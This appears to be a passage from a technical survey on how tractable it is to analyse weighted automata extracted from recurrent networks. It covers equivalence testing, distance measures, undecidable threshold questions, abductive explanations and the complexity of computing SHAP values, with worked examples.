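- A question is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, which would mean that P = NP.
- A question is #P-hard if it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of such problems, for example the number of ways to make a logical formula true.
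- A question is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly for every input, however long it runs.

Barceló and colleagues compared how hard it is to answer three questions about decision diagrams (a generalization of decision trees), linear classifiers and feedforward neural networks. The questions were how few changes to an input would alter the output, how few of the input's values are enough to guarantee the output, and how many ways of filling in a partial input lead to a given output. As most people would expect, every question was hardest, or tied for hardest, for neural networks. Which of the other two models is easier depends on the question. Finding the smallest set of values that guarantees the output is tractable for linear classifiers and NP-hard for decision diagrams, while counting the ways to fill in a partial input is tractable for decision diagrams and #P-hard for linear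 classifiers.

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) calls a model interpretable if a computer can find an explanation efficiently, and uninterpretable if it can't. Later papers, including *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) and *Additive Models Explained* (2025), apply complexity theory to other models. For WAs, most of the answers come from automata theory, and some are decades older than the 2024 criterion.

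### Totals and products

Computing the value of one string is easy for both WAs and networks. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that the sum of a WA's values over all strings of a given length can also be computed in polynomial time. For recurrent networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with 0, computing this sum is #P-hard. Such a network can take a string of 0s and 1s as truth values for the variables of a logical formula, and output 1 if they make the formula true and 0 otherwise. The sum of its outputs is then the number of ways to make the formula true.

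One can also multiply two WAs to get a WA that has a state for every pair of states, one from each, and whose value on a string is the product of their two values. Multiplying the letter counter by itself gives a four-state WA that computes the square of the number of a's. Its values on all strings of length ten add up to 28,160, or 27.5 per string. Subtracting 25, the square of the average count, leaves a variance of 2.5. An analyst can therefore find the average and variance of a WA's outputs without listing any strings.

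We can sum a WA's weights over only the strings with some property by multiplying the WA by a deterministic automaton that gives those strings 1 and all others 0. Ctrl-G uses this idea when it pairs the states of a hidden Markov model (HMM) with those of an automaton that checks a constraint.

Polynomial-time algorithms can still be slow. The product of two 175-state WAs has 30,625 states, so the matrix for each symbol has about 940 million entries. Multiplying more automata together quickly becomes impractical because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of automata.

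### Testing whether two automata are equivalent

Two WAs are equivalent if they give every string the same value. There are infinitely many strings to compare, but linear algebra reduces the task to a few of them. Kiefer (2020), in *Notes on Equivalence and Minimization of Weighted Automata*, describes the algorithm:

1. Combine the two WAs into one that computes the difference between their values. Its state vector is the first WA's state vector followed by the negative of the second's.
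2. Start a list with the initial vector. Extend each vector on the list by every symbol, and add the result only if it is not a linear combination of vectors already there.
3. When nothing new appears, multiply each vector on the list by the final vector. The WAs are equivalent if every result is 0.

The list can't have more vectors than the two WAs have states in total. Every state vector the combined WA can reach is a linear combination of the listed vectors, so if all the vectors on the list give 0, every string does too.

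When the algorithm is applied to the original letter counter and its version in a different basis, the combined WA has four states and the final vector (0, 1, −1, 2).

| String | Combined state vector | Added to the list? | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | (1, 0, −2, −1) | yes | 0 |
| a | (1, 1, −3, −2) | yes | 0 |
| b | (1, 0, −2, −1) | no, same as for the empty string | |
| aa | (1, 2, −4, −3) | no, twice the vector for a minus the one for the empty string | |
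| ab | (1, 1, −3, −2) | no, same as for a | |

The algorithm stops after five short strings, having proved that the two counters agree on strings of every length.

If two WAs with n₁ and n₂ states are not equivalent, the algorithm returns a string of at most n₁ + n₂ − 1 symbols on which they differ. For two 175-state WAs over 20 symbols, trying every string up to that length would mean checking about 10⁴⁵⁴ of them. But Kiefer's bound on the algorithm's running time corresponds to roughly 860 million arithmetic operations, which a laptop can do in seconds. A similar algorithm finds the smallest equivalent WA. *On the Complexity of Equivalence and Minimisation for Q-weighted Automata* (Kiefer, Murawski and colleagues, 2013) also gives a randomized equivalence test that runs well on parallel hardware.

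Surprisingly, weights make equivalence easier to decide. For non-deterministic automata that only accept or reject, the problem is PSPACE-complete, according to *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP. Linear algebra works for WAs because they add up the weights of their runs. It doesn't help with automata that only accept or reject, because they accept a string whenever at least one run accepts it.

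The test is less useful for extracted automata, because their weights are approximate. The faulty letter counter from earlier, with −0.0001 in place of the 0 in A_a, is still correct on all strings with at most two a's, but it gives 2.9999 on "aaa". The test correctly reports a difference and returns a string of three letters, the longest the bound allows. But it doesn't measure how large the difference can get. On a hundred a's, the faulty counter gives about 84.6 instead of 100.

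### Measuring how far apart two models are

The *total variation distance* between two models that assign probabilities to strings is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of strings. If this distance is 0.02 and one model produces a forbidden phrase with probability 0.10, the other does so with probability between 0.08 and 0.12.

Computing this distance is much harder than deciding equivalence. *On Computing the Total Variation Distance of Hidden Markov Models* (Kiefer, 2018) proves that no algorithm can always decide whether the distance between two HMMs is greater than a given threshold. An algorithm can approximate the distance to any desired precision, but this is #P-hard, even for HMMs that generate only finitely many strings.

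In the hardness proof, the allowed error shrinks exponentially as the HMMs grow. An analyst who needs the distance only to within 0.01 can estimate it by sampling strings from the first HMM, computing 1 − q/p for each (where p and q are its probabilities under the first and second HMM), replacing negative results with 0, and taking the average. About 18,400 samples are enough for 95 percent confidence. The method doesn't work for a spectral WA with negative values, because one can't sample from it.

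A different distance, the sum of squared differences over all strings, can be computed in polynomial time. The difference between two WAs is a WA, as is the square of that difference, so computing the distance again means summing a WA's weights over all strings. No such construction exists for the absolute values that total variation requires.

But the squared distance can be misleading. Suppose two models generate strings of 20 letters over {a, b}, one always starting with a and the other with b, and the remaining letters are uniformly random. The models have no strings in common, so the total variation distance is 1, the largest possible. But each string has a probability of only about 0.000002 under the model that generates it, so the squared distance is less than 0.000004.

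### Searching for a string with a high value

Someone auditing a model might ask whether any string gets a score above some threshold. Nasu and Honda proved in 1969 that this question is undecidable for probabilistic automata that accept each string with some probability. These differ from the probabilistic automata discussed earlier, which generate strings. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (Rote, 2024) shows that the question is undecidable even with seven states and four symbols. Since these automata are WAs, the question is undecidable for WAs too.

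The proof uses a puzzle that no algorithm can always solve, the Post Correspondence Problem. Each domino in a set has one word on its top half and another on its bottom half. Can one lay out a row of dominoes, with as many copies of each as needed, so that the top and bottom spell the same text? Rote builds a WA that reads a row of dominoes as its string. It writes the two texts as digits after a decimal point, using 11 and 12 for the two letters of a binary alphabet. With t for the top number, b for the bottom number and d for the number of digits in the top text, the WA computes

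10^(−2d) / 99 − (t − b)²

If the texts match, the squared term is 0 and the value is positive. If they don't, the squared term is always larger than the first term, so the value is negative. For the texts 1112 and 1111, the squared term is 10⁻⁸, about a hundred times larger than the first. A program that could tell whether some non-empty string has a positive value would therefore solve the domino puzzle. Six states are enough for this WA, because it only has to track t, b, their squares, their product and a constant.

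No algorithm can determine for every weighted automaton whether it gives any string a negative value. This is a practical problem for extracted automata, which often give some strings negative values. An analyst can find examples by testing strings, as Ayache and colleagues did, but if the tests find none, untested strings may still have negative values.

Asking for a less precise answer doesn't help in general. In *When are Emptiness and Containment Decidable for Probabilistic Automata?*, Daviaud, Jurdziński and colleagues (2018) consider the easier task of distinguishing automata that accept some string with probability above 1/2 by a stated margin from those that accept no string with probability above 1/2. This is also undecidable, but they prove it decidable if the number of runs grows at most polynomially with the length of the string. Each random choice makes a run less probable, and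 the number of runs grows too slowly to make up for this, so a program can ignore runs with very many choices. The exact threshold question remains undecidable even if the number of runs grows only linearly. If there is a fixed limit on the number of runs, the exact question becomes decidable, and *Decision Questions for Probabilistic Automata on Small Alphabets* (2021) notes that it is in NP. Automata with few runs are therefore easier for both computers to analyze and people to follow.

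HMMs and other models that generate strings are an exception to the undecidability result. The probabilities they assign to all strings sum to 1, so only a few strings can be very probable. *Computing the Most Probable String with a Probabilistic Finite State Machine* (de la Higuera and Oncina, 2013) proves that in an automaton with n states, a string with probability p has at most (n + 1)²/p symbols. A program looking for a string with a probability of at least 0.01 in a 30-state automaton can therefore ignore strings longer than 96,100 symbols.

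Finding the most probable string is still NP-hard. A common shortcut is to find the most probable run and return the string it produces. This can fail because several runs may produce the same string. If one run produces "b" with probability 0.4 and two others each produce "a" with probability 0.3, the shortcut returns "b" although "a" has a total probability of 0.6. De la Higuera and Oncina tried the shortcut on 464 artificial automata, and it returned the wrong string in 63 percent of cases. The wrong string ranked about ninth on average and 277th at worst. In a PDFA, each string has only one run, so the shortcut always works.

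De la Higuera and Oncina's exact algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the automaton and in 1/p, where p is the probability of the most probable string, so it is fast when p isn't too small. They excluded only 16 of their original 480 automata because p was too small. The problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm is fast on every automaton unless P = NP, but many automata may still be easy.

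### Finding the reasons for one decision

Questions about a single output are closer to what people usually call an explanation. In *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026) study deterministic automata that accept or reject their input. An *abductive explanation* is a minimal set of positions whose letters guarantee the decision, whatever letters the other positions contain. A *contrastive explanation* is a minimal set of positions where changing the letters can reverse the decision. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) uses the same two notions.

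In one of their examples, an automaton rejects the string "accc". The only four-letter strings it accepts are "abcd", "bccc", "bcda", and "ab" followed by any letter from c to z and then e. The letters in positions 1 and 2 are enough to explain the rejection, since no accepted string starts with "ac". Positions 1 and 4 are also enough. Changing position 1 (giving "bccc") or positions 2 and 4 together (giving "abcd") would get the string accepted. Position 3 appears in none of these explanations, so it is irrelevant to the decision.

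To find one abductive explanation, the algorithm starts with all positions fixed and frees them one at a time. After freeing each one, it checks whether the automaton could now reach the opposite decision and, if so, fixes that position again. This takes time proportional to the number of symbols, the number of states and the square of the string's length.

There may be exponentially many explanations, so listing them all can take much longer than finding one. In the experiments, the average string had 50 abductive and 255 contrastive explanations. Cuartas Granada and colleagues summarize the abductive explanations by calculating the share that include each position in the string. For "accc", position 1 appears in all of them, and positions 2 and 4 each appear in half. They tested how fast their method runs, but not whether its explanations help people.

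They also argue against treating a deterministic automaton as its own explanation. One of their automata accepts "bbbbb" and reaches an accepting state after two letters. A person tracing the run would naturally attribute acceptance to the first two b's, but the third b alone guarantees acceptance of any five-letter string. They prove that some languages require automata with exponentially many states even though every decision has a short explanation. A program can therefore give a short, correct reason for an automaton's output even when the automaton is too large for anyone to read.

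The algorithm doesn't work for WAs that accept a string when its value exceeds a threshold. The obstacle is 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. Its input is a list of conditions such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₅ is true", and the task is to decide whether some choice of truth values satisfies them all. A small deterministic automaton can check one condition while reading the truth values as a string. A WA that adds the outputs of one such automaton per condition counts how many conditions hold. With 50 conditions, some string gets a value above 49.5 exactly when some choice of truth values satisfies all of them. So it is NP-hard even to decide whether every string of a given length has a value below the threshold.

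### Comparison with recurrent networks

*Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) analyzes language models with a single recurrent layer, ReLU units and rational weights. It proves that four problems are undecidable for these networks: testing equivalence, minimizing a network, finding the most probable string, and determining whether a network's probabilities over all finite strings sum to 1. The table compares the main results, and its entries for totals and explanations assume that the network outputs a number or a decision for the whole string.

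| Question | Deterministic automaton | WA | ReLU recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of one string | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Total over all strings of one length | polynomial | polynomial | #P-hard |
| Equivalence of two models | polynomial | polynomial | undecidable |
| Smallest equivalent model | polynomial | polynomial | undecidable |
| One abductive explanation | polynomial | NP-hard (with a threshold) | NP-hard |
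| Most probable string | polynomial (PDFA) | NP-hard (HMM) | undecidable |
| Whether any string exceeds a threshold | polynomial (PDFA) | undecidable | undecidable |

*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proves the result in the last network entry for searches restricted to the strings that a given finite automaton accepts. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* finds a similar contrast between WAs and networks for SHAP values, though the contrast depends on the SHAP variant.

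These theorems overstate the practical gap. Real networks store numbers with limited precision and process texts of limited length, so most of the questions are decidable for them in principle. Chen and colleagues show that finding a network's most probable string is NP-complete if the string's length is at most polynomial. The problem is also NP-hard for HMMs with a length limit, so HMMs mostly lose their advantage on this question. WAs keep their advantage on totals and equivalence. Even for strings of one fixed length, an algorithm that decides whether two networks agree could solve 3-SAT, by comparing a network that checks whether a string satisfies the formula with one that always outputs 0.

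"NP-hard" now implies less about running times than many people used to assume. Researchers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which stated that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables, to conclude that an NP-hard problem takes exponential time. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a computer-checked proof, which Lance Fortnow discusses in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The same month, Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which gives an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential function of the number of variables. NP-hardness still rules out polynomial-time algorithms unless P = NP, which remains an open question. But the hardness of 3-SAT is no longer a reason to think that finding a string of length n above a threshold takes time exponential in n. The undecidability results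 don't depend on any such hypothesis.

### What the criterion leaves out

The complexity criterion is precise and allows definite comparisons between classes of models. It also correctly treats a linear second-order recurrent network and the equivalent WA alike, since they are the same model. Under this criterion, the claim that WAs are more transparent than nonlinear networks has a clear meaning and can be proved for totals and equivalence.

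But the results concern the hardest cases in a class. The threshold question is undecidable in general for WAs whose number of runs grows linearly. The letter counter is one of these, but its answer is easy to find: some string exceeds any given threshold, because one can always add more a's. Small automata can also be hard to analyze. Rote describes a single seven-state automaton with fixed transition weights for which no algorithm can answer the threshold question for every starting distribution.

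Measuring running time relative to model size also favors needlessly large models. A table that lists the output for every combination of 20 yes-or-no inputs has over a million rows, but a program can answer any of Barceló and colleagues' questions about such tables in time polynomial in their size. By this criterion, these tables are more interpretable on the counting question than linear classifiers, which need only 21 numbers for the same inputs.

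Barceló and colleagues don't claim that theirs is the right definition of interpretability. Most definitions refer to people, as they point out, but the complexity criterion does not. The original letter counter and its disguised version have the same number of states, and a computer can answer the tractable questions about either almost instantly, but a person would recognize only the original as a counter.

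## Computing Shapley attributions for weighted automata

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is a popular way to measure how much each symbol of the input contributed to an output. To shed light on the transparency of weighted automata (WAs), Marzouk and de la Higuera proved that a program can compute a WA's exact SHAP values in polynomial time if the inputs come from a Markov chain, a random process in which each symbol depends only on the one before. For recurrent networks with ReLU units, computing SHAP values is NP-hard. But this contrast depends on which form of SHAP one computes and on whether the model returns a number or a decision.

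### What a SHAP value measures

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee applied it to machine learning in 2017, with the parts of the input as the players. For a string, imagine that all the symbols start out hidden and someone reveals them one at a time in random order. Each time, the model's expected output changes. The SHAP value of a position is the change it causes, averaged over all possible orders. With n positions, the formula for position i is

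φ_i = sum over all sets S without i of |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here v(S) is the expected output when only the symbols at the positions in S are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the positions in S come before i.

The expected output depends on how one fills in the hidden positions. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* compares three methods:

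- Conditional SHAP considers only strings that agree with the known symbols, in proportion to their probability.
- Interventional SHAP draws a random string without regard to the known symbols, and copies its symbols into the hidden positions.
- Baseline SHAP copies the hidden symbols from one fixed reference string.

For example, a three-state WA can count how often "ab" occurs in a string. State 1 is initial, state 3 is final, and both have loops on either letter. An arrow on a leads from state 1 to state 2, and an arrow on b leads from state 2 to state 3. All weights are 1, so the value of "ab" is 1. Suppose that inputs have two letters, the first letter is equally likely to be a or b, and the second is b with probability 1/4 after an a and 1/2 after a b. The expected outputs are then:

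| Known symbols | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| a in position 1 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| b in position 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The second row shows the difference. If only the a is known, the output is 1 when the second letter is b. Conditional SHAP uses the probability of b after an a, which is 1/4, while interventional SHAP uses the overall probability of b in position 2, which is 3/8.

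In the conditional form, the a raises the expected output by 1/8 if it is added first and by 2/3 if it is added second. The average is 19/48, and the same calculation gives the b 23/48. The interventional values are 18/48 and 24/48. Both pairs add up to 7/8, which is the actual output (1) minus the average output (1/8). SHAP values always add up in this way, which matters for the hardness proofs.

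Baseline values depend heavily on the reference string. With "bb" as the reference, the a gets all the credit, because changing the first letter is enough to produce "ab". With "aa", the b gets all the credit, and with "ba" the two letters share it equally. The interventional values are the averages of these baseline values over random reference strings.

### The proof for Markov chains

Applying the definition directly would take far too long. For a string of 30 letters over a two-letter alphabet, there are about 206 trillion ways to choose the known positions and then fill in the rest. Marzouk and de la Higuera avoid listing them by expressing the whole calculation as operations on automata.

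They write each set of known positions as a pattern, with # for a hidden symbol. The patterns for "ab" are ##, a#, #b and ab. A pattern is a string, so an automaton can read it. The proof uses the product of two WAs and the sum of a WA's values over all strings of one length, both computable in polynomial time. It also uses a transducer, a WA that reads two strings of equal length in parallel. Projection combines a WA with a transducer and sums over all first strings, leaving a WA that reads only the second.

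The calculation then has four steps:

1. Build a transducer that reads a string and a pattern, and returns the probability of the string given the pattern's known symbols.
2. Project the original WA through this transducer. The result is a WA that reads a pattern and returns the expected output. For the four patterns above, it returns 1/8, 1/4, 1/3 and 1.
3. Multiply it by a WA that gives equal weight to all patterns of the input with a chosen number of hidden positions, and 0 to all other patterns.
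4. Sum over all patterns. Then do the same with position i hidden in every pattern, and subtract.

The SHAP value divides the difference for each number m of known positions by m and adds the results from m = 1 to n. For the a in "ab", m = 1 contributes 1/16, the average of 1/8 for a# and 0 for #b. With m = 2 the difference is 2/3, which contributes 1/3, so the total is 19/48. The paper's printed formula omits the case where every position is known, so it would return 1/16, and its weights are also wrong for longer strings. Neither error affects the theorem, since the corrected formula requires the same operations.

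The first step is the difficult one. The probability of a string given a pattern is the string's probability divided by the pattern's, provided the string fits the pattern. A WA can compute the string's probability and check the fit, but WAs can't divide in general.

Marzouk and de la Higuera avoid this problem by using the structure of a Markov chain. The probability of the pattern a#a#b is a product of three factors: the probability of an a in position 1, of an a in position 3 given the one in position 1, and of a b in position 5 given the a in position 3. Each factor after the first depends only on two neighboring known symbols and their positions. The states of a deterministic automaton can record the last known symbol and its position, and each arrow that reads a known symbol can have the reciprocal of the matching factor as its weight. The automaton has only one run on each pattern,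 so its value is the product of these reciprocals, which is 1 divided by the pattern's probability.

The proof assumes that every probability in the chain is above zero. This assumption seems to be mostly for convenience, because if the input can occur, all of its patterns have positive probability. Marzouk and de la Higuera also point out that the method extends to n-gram models, in which each symbol depends on several previous ones, if n is small.

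The construction runs in polynomial time but is impractical as written. For the three-state WA and a string of 30 letters, multiplying all the automata could give about 750 million states. Most of these states are useless because several of the automata track the same position. A program in which the automata share one position counter would need fewer than 6,000 numbers at each position.

### Inputs from a hidden Markov model

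The reciprocal trick fails for a hidden Markov model (HMM) because the probability of a pattern is a sum over many hidden-state sequences, and the reciprocal of a sum isn't the sum of the reciprocals. According to *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, conditional SHAP for WAs is #P-hard when the inputs come from an HMM, and NP-hard even when they come from a finite dataset.

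This difficulty comes from the distribution of the inputs, not from the automaton. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) proves that conditional SHAP is hard even for a function that just returns one feature of its input, if the inputs come from a naive Bayes model. Such a model, in which the features are independent given one hidden variable, is equivalent to an HMM that never leaves its first state. A very small WA can return one symbol of a string, so making the surrogate simpler won't help.

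The 2025 paper proves that interventional and baseline SHAP, which require no division, take polynomial time for WAs with HMM inputs. The proof uses automata that read up to four strings at once, but a simpler way to see the result is to run the HMM and the WA side by side. The HMM emits a symbol at every position. The WA reads that symbol if the position is hidden and the input's symbol if it is known. A program can process all sets of known positions together by keeping a separate total for each number of known positions so far. With ten states in each model and a string of 30 symbols, this takes fewer than 20 million multiplications per SHAP value.

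| Source of the inputs | Interventional SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Independent positions | polynomial | polynomial |
| Markov chain | polynomial | polynomial |
| Finite dataset | polynomial | NP-hard |
| HMM | polynomial | #P-hard |

The 2025 paper also covers global SHAP values, which average a position's SHAP value over all inputs of a given length. For WAs, the global interventional and baseline values also take polynomial time to compute. These results are closer to practice than the 2024 theorem, since popular programs such as KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP usually compute interventional values. Neither paper includes experiments, so it is unknown how well the algorithms would run on WAs extracted from real networks.

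### Scores and decisions

The 2025 paper proves that computing interventional SHAP is NP-hard for recurrent networks with ReLU units, even if all the symbols are independent. The networks in this proof output 1 to accept a string and 0 to reject it.

The proof uses the fact that SHAP values add up to the actual output minus the average output. If all strings are equally likely, the average output is the share of strings that the network accepts. An algorithm for SHAP values could therefore be used to determine whether the network accepts any string of a given length. The paper shows that this question is NP-hard using the *closest string problem*. Given several strings of equal length and a number k, the problem is to decide whether some string differs from each of them in at most k positions. For "aaa" and "bbb", the answer is yes if k is 2 but no if k is 1, because the differences from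 the two strings always add up to 3.

The paper builds a network with one group of units for each given string. As the network reads its input, each group counts the mismatches between the input and its string. At the last symbol, the group subtracts the limit k, and the ReLU function replaces a negative result with 0, leaving the number of mismatches above k. The network accepts if all the groups end at 0, so it accepts some string exactly when the closest string problem has a solution.

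The theorem for WAs concerns a model that returns a number, so the comparison isn't yet fair. A WA can be turned into a classifier that accepts a string whenever its value reaches a threshold. The paper doesn't consider this case, but its argument still applies. The previous section used 3-SAT to show that deciding whether such a classifier accepts at least one string of a given length is NP-hard. The reduction from this problem to computing SHAP values works for any model that accepts or rejects, so interventional SHAP is also NP-hard for WAs with a threshold.

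We can also compare the two models when both return numbers. Summing the outputs of a ReLU network over all strings of one length is #P-hard, as the previous section explained. SHAP values would reveal this sum, so they are just as hard to compute. With equally likely strings, the results for interventional SHAP are:

| Model | Returns a number | Accepts or rejects by a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| WA | polynomial | NP-hard |
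| ReLU recurrent network | #P-hard | NP-hard |

The advantage of WAs is therefore real for scores, but it disappears for decisions based on a threshold.

The 2025 paper finds the same pattern for ensembles of decision trees. Computing baseline SHAP takes polynomial time if the ensemble adds up its trees' outputs, but is NP-hard if the trees vote. The hardness proof is a reduction from 3-SAT. Each of the m conditions in the 3-SAT problem has its own tree, which votes yes only if the condition holds and an extra variable is true. Another m − 1 trees always vote no, so a majority votes yes only if all m of the condition trees do. The extra variable then has a positive SHAP value exactly when some choice of truth values satisfies all the conditions.

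A smooth function such as the sigmoid, which many classifiers use to turn a score into a probability, can cause the same problem as a threshold. The 2025 paper shows that computing exact baseline SHAP values is intractable even for a single sigmoid unit, whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs. A WA can compute such a sum, so the problem is also intractable for a WA followed by a sigmoid. An analyst who wants exact values in polynomial time has to explain the score rather than the probability.

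However, explaining the score can misrepresent the decision. Suppose a filter gives three words in a message 3, 3 and 1 points, and blocks the message if the total is at least 6. Compared with a reference message that scores 0, the SHAP values for the score are 3, 3 and 1. For the decision they are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, because the third word never changes the decision. Checking whether an input ever affects a weighted vote is coNP-complete, and the 2025 paper uses this problem to prove that baseline SHAP is hard for ReLU networks. A WA with a threshold can represent the same votes, so its baseline SHAP values are also hard to compute.

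Deterministic automata that accept or reject are an exception, because each is already a WA with values 0 and 1 and needs no threshold on a sum. The polynomial-time algorithms therefore apply to their decisions.

### Tensor trains and later surrogates

*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) extended the results to tensor trains. A tensor train computes its output as a product of matrices, one for each input position. For strings of a fixed length, it generalizes a WA by allowing a symbol to have a different matrix at each position.

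They prove that interventional SHAP for tensor trains can be computed in polynomial time and is fast on parallel hardware. With enough processors, the running time grows roughly with the square of the logarithm of the input length. This is mainly because processors can multiply neighboring matrices in pairs, so a product of 1,024 matrices takes ten rounds. Linear recurrent networks are fast for the same reason. The result also covers decision trees, ensembles that add up their trees' outputs, linear models and linear recurrent networks. The inputs can come from any distribution that a tensor train can represent, including those of HMMs.

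However, linearity alone does not make SHAP values tractable to compute. Tensor networks generalize tensor trains by connecting the small tables in any arrangement, not just a chain, and Marzouk and colleagues prove that computing SHAP values for tensor networks is #P-hard. They still describe tensor networks as having "enhanced transparency", the phrase the earlier paper applied to WAs.

Some nonlinear networks, however, can be tractable like linear models if they are narrow. In a binarized neural network, every weight and every unit's output is either −1 or +1. Computing SHAP values for these networks is hard even with a single hidden layer, but it takes polynomial time if the width, the number of units per layer, has a fixed limit. The method converts the network into a tensor train, which takes time that includes a factor of R^W, where W is the width and R measures how many inputs have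 to agree before a unit switches on. If R is 10, this factor is 100,000 for a width of 5 and 10⁵⁰ for a width of 50.

*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) fits a tensor network to another model as a surrogate and computes Shapley values from it. For a model with 30 inputs, computing each value requires evaluating the surrogate 60 times and solving a small system of equations, whereas using the definition directly requires about a billion evaluations. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) structures the surrogate like the graph being explained. If the graph is close enough to a tree and the surrogate's internal tables stay small, the amount of computation grows in proportion to the size of the graph.

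The size a tensor train needs depends on how its inputs interact. Suppose we split the positions into two groups and tabulate the expected output for every choice of known positions, with one group's choices as rows and the other's as columns. *Cut Rank of Coalitional Value Tensors Counts Cross-Cut Harsanyi Interactions* (2026) shows that the rank of this table is within two of the rank of a matrix of interactions between the groups. A tensor train can therefore be small if few kinds of interaction cross each split, much as a WA can be small if its Hankel matrix has low rank.

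*QuadraSHAP* (2026) points out that such values are exact for the surrogate but not for the model in use. The same is true of values computed from an extracted WA. *Verified SHAP* (2026) avoids the surrogate by computing provable bounds on the interventional SHAP values of the neural network itself.

### Objections to SHAP

A fast algorithm for SHAP values is useful only if the values explain something. Marzouk and de la Higuera proved their 2024 theorem for the conditional form of SHAP. Janzing and colleagues had argued in 2020 that this form can give credit to inputs the model ignores, and that an attribution should instead reflect what happens when someone changes an input.

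For example, suppose a WA returns 1 if the first letter is a and 0 otherwise, with the same inputs as in the "ab" example. On "ab", the conditional SHAP values are 7/12 for the a and −1/12 for the b. The b gets a negative value, even though the WA never uses the second letter, because a b there makes it less likely that the first letter is an a. Interventional SHAP gives 1/2 to the a and 0 to the b.

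One argument for the conditional form is that interventional SHAP evaluates the model on strings that might never occur. If the known symbol is a q, for example, interventional SHAP may put an x after it, even if the data contain no such pair. This is a serious problem for an extracted WA, since its values on strings unlike those used in the extraction can be arbitrary. The two forms agree when the positions are independent, but in most sequence data the positions are dependent.

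Xuanxiang Huang and João Marques-Silva raised a different objection in papers such as *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They argue that SHAP can give more credit to an input that is irrelevant to a decision than to a relevant one. An input is relevant in their sense if it belongs to some abductive explanation, a minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the decision.

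The automaton from the previous section that rejects "accc", where position 3 is irrelevant, turns out to be an example. If all 26 letters are equally likely at every position, the SHAP values are:

| Position | Letter | Relevant to the rejection? | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | yes | −0.0094 |
| 2 | c | yes | 0.0030 |
| 3 | c | no | 0.0035 |
| 4 | c | yes | 0.0029 |

Position 3 has a larger value than positions 2 and 4. The letters are independent here, so the conditional and interventional forms give the same values.

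One reply is that SHAP measures a position's average effect on the output, and position 3 has such an effect even though it doesn't matter for this decision. With all letters hidden, the automaton accepts 27 of the 456,976 possible strings. If only the c in position 3 is known, it accepts 3 of 17,576, which is almost three times the proportion. But many people would read the table as a list of reasons for the rejection, and for that purpose it is misleading.

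Another response is to repair SHAP, which is the aim of *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024). For example, one could set v(S) to 1 if the known symbols guarantee the decision and to 0 if they don't. Irrelevant positions then always get 0. For "accc", position 1 gets 2/3, positions 2 and 4 get 1/6 each, and position 3 gets 0. But v(S) is then no longer an average of the automaton's outputs, so the polynomial-time theorems don't apply.

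Marzouk and de la Higuera acknowledge the dispute over SHAP's foundations. The tensor network paper states that it aims to analyze a widely used method, not to defend the principles behind it. That is reasonable for complexity theory, but an argument that WAs are transparent must show that SHAP values are good explanations as well as quick to compute.

### What the theorems establish about transparency

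The theorems support query tractability for one question, which is how much credit each symbol gets for a WA's numerical output. SHAP values also have an advantage over inspecting states and weights, because they depend only on the function the WA computes. The letter counter and its disguised version have the same SHAP values on every string, so two analysts who extract different automata for the same function will get the same attributions.

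A person may not be able to understand a model even if its SHAP values can be computed in polynomial time. The same algorithms that work for weighted automata also work for an ensemble of a thousand regression trees, which nobody could read.

A list of SHAP values can also fail to show what a small WA does. Consider a function that starts at −0.55, adds 0.75 if the first letter is a, and adds 0.8 if the second letter is b. With the same inputs as before, it matches the WA that counts "ab" in its output on "ab" (1), its average output (1/8), and its interventional SHAP values on "ab" (18/48 and 24/48). But it scores the two letters separately, whereas the WA responds only when they occur together. An analyst can tell which of the two functions the model computes from the diagram of the three-state WA, but not from the SHAP values for "ab".

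## Whether an explanation of the surrogate holds for the network

When an analyst studies a weighted automaton (WA) in place of a network, the findings are about the WA. Some of them also hold for the network if the two models give similar outputs, but others hold only if the models also compute those outputs in the same way.

### Outputs and mechanisms

Two networks can produce the same outputs by different mechanisms. Over the alphabet {a, b}, one network might count the a's directly, while another counts the b's and subtracts that number from the length of the string. No test of their outputs can distinguish them. But if an engineer freezes the counting unit in each network after the fifth symbol, the first ignores every later a, while the second counts every later letter as an a.

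A theorem by Agarwal and colleagues provides a less artificial case. Their recurrence gives exactly the same output as an attention layer, but the two store information differently. An analyst can remove the third symbol's influence from the attention layer by dropping one position from the weighted average. In the recurrence, that symbol is already part of a running average, so setting any one number to zero won't remove it. Shai and colleagues mention another example, a transformer with hand-picked weights that predicts perfectly without representing beliefs linearly.

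What has to agree depends on what the analyst wants to do.

| Use of the surrogate | What has to agree |
|---|---|
| Predict outputs on new strings from a known source | Outputs, on average over that source |
| Compute interventional SHAP values | Outputs on strings that mix symbols from different inputs |
| Show that no string of some length scores above a limit | Outputs on every string of that length, within a known error |
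| Find a string with a bad output | Nothing, if the analyst then runs the network on that string |
| Predict what happens if someone edits the network | The mechanism |

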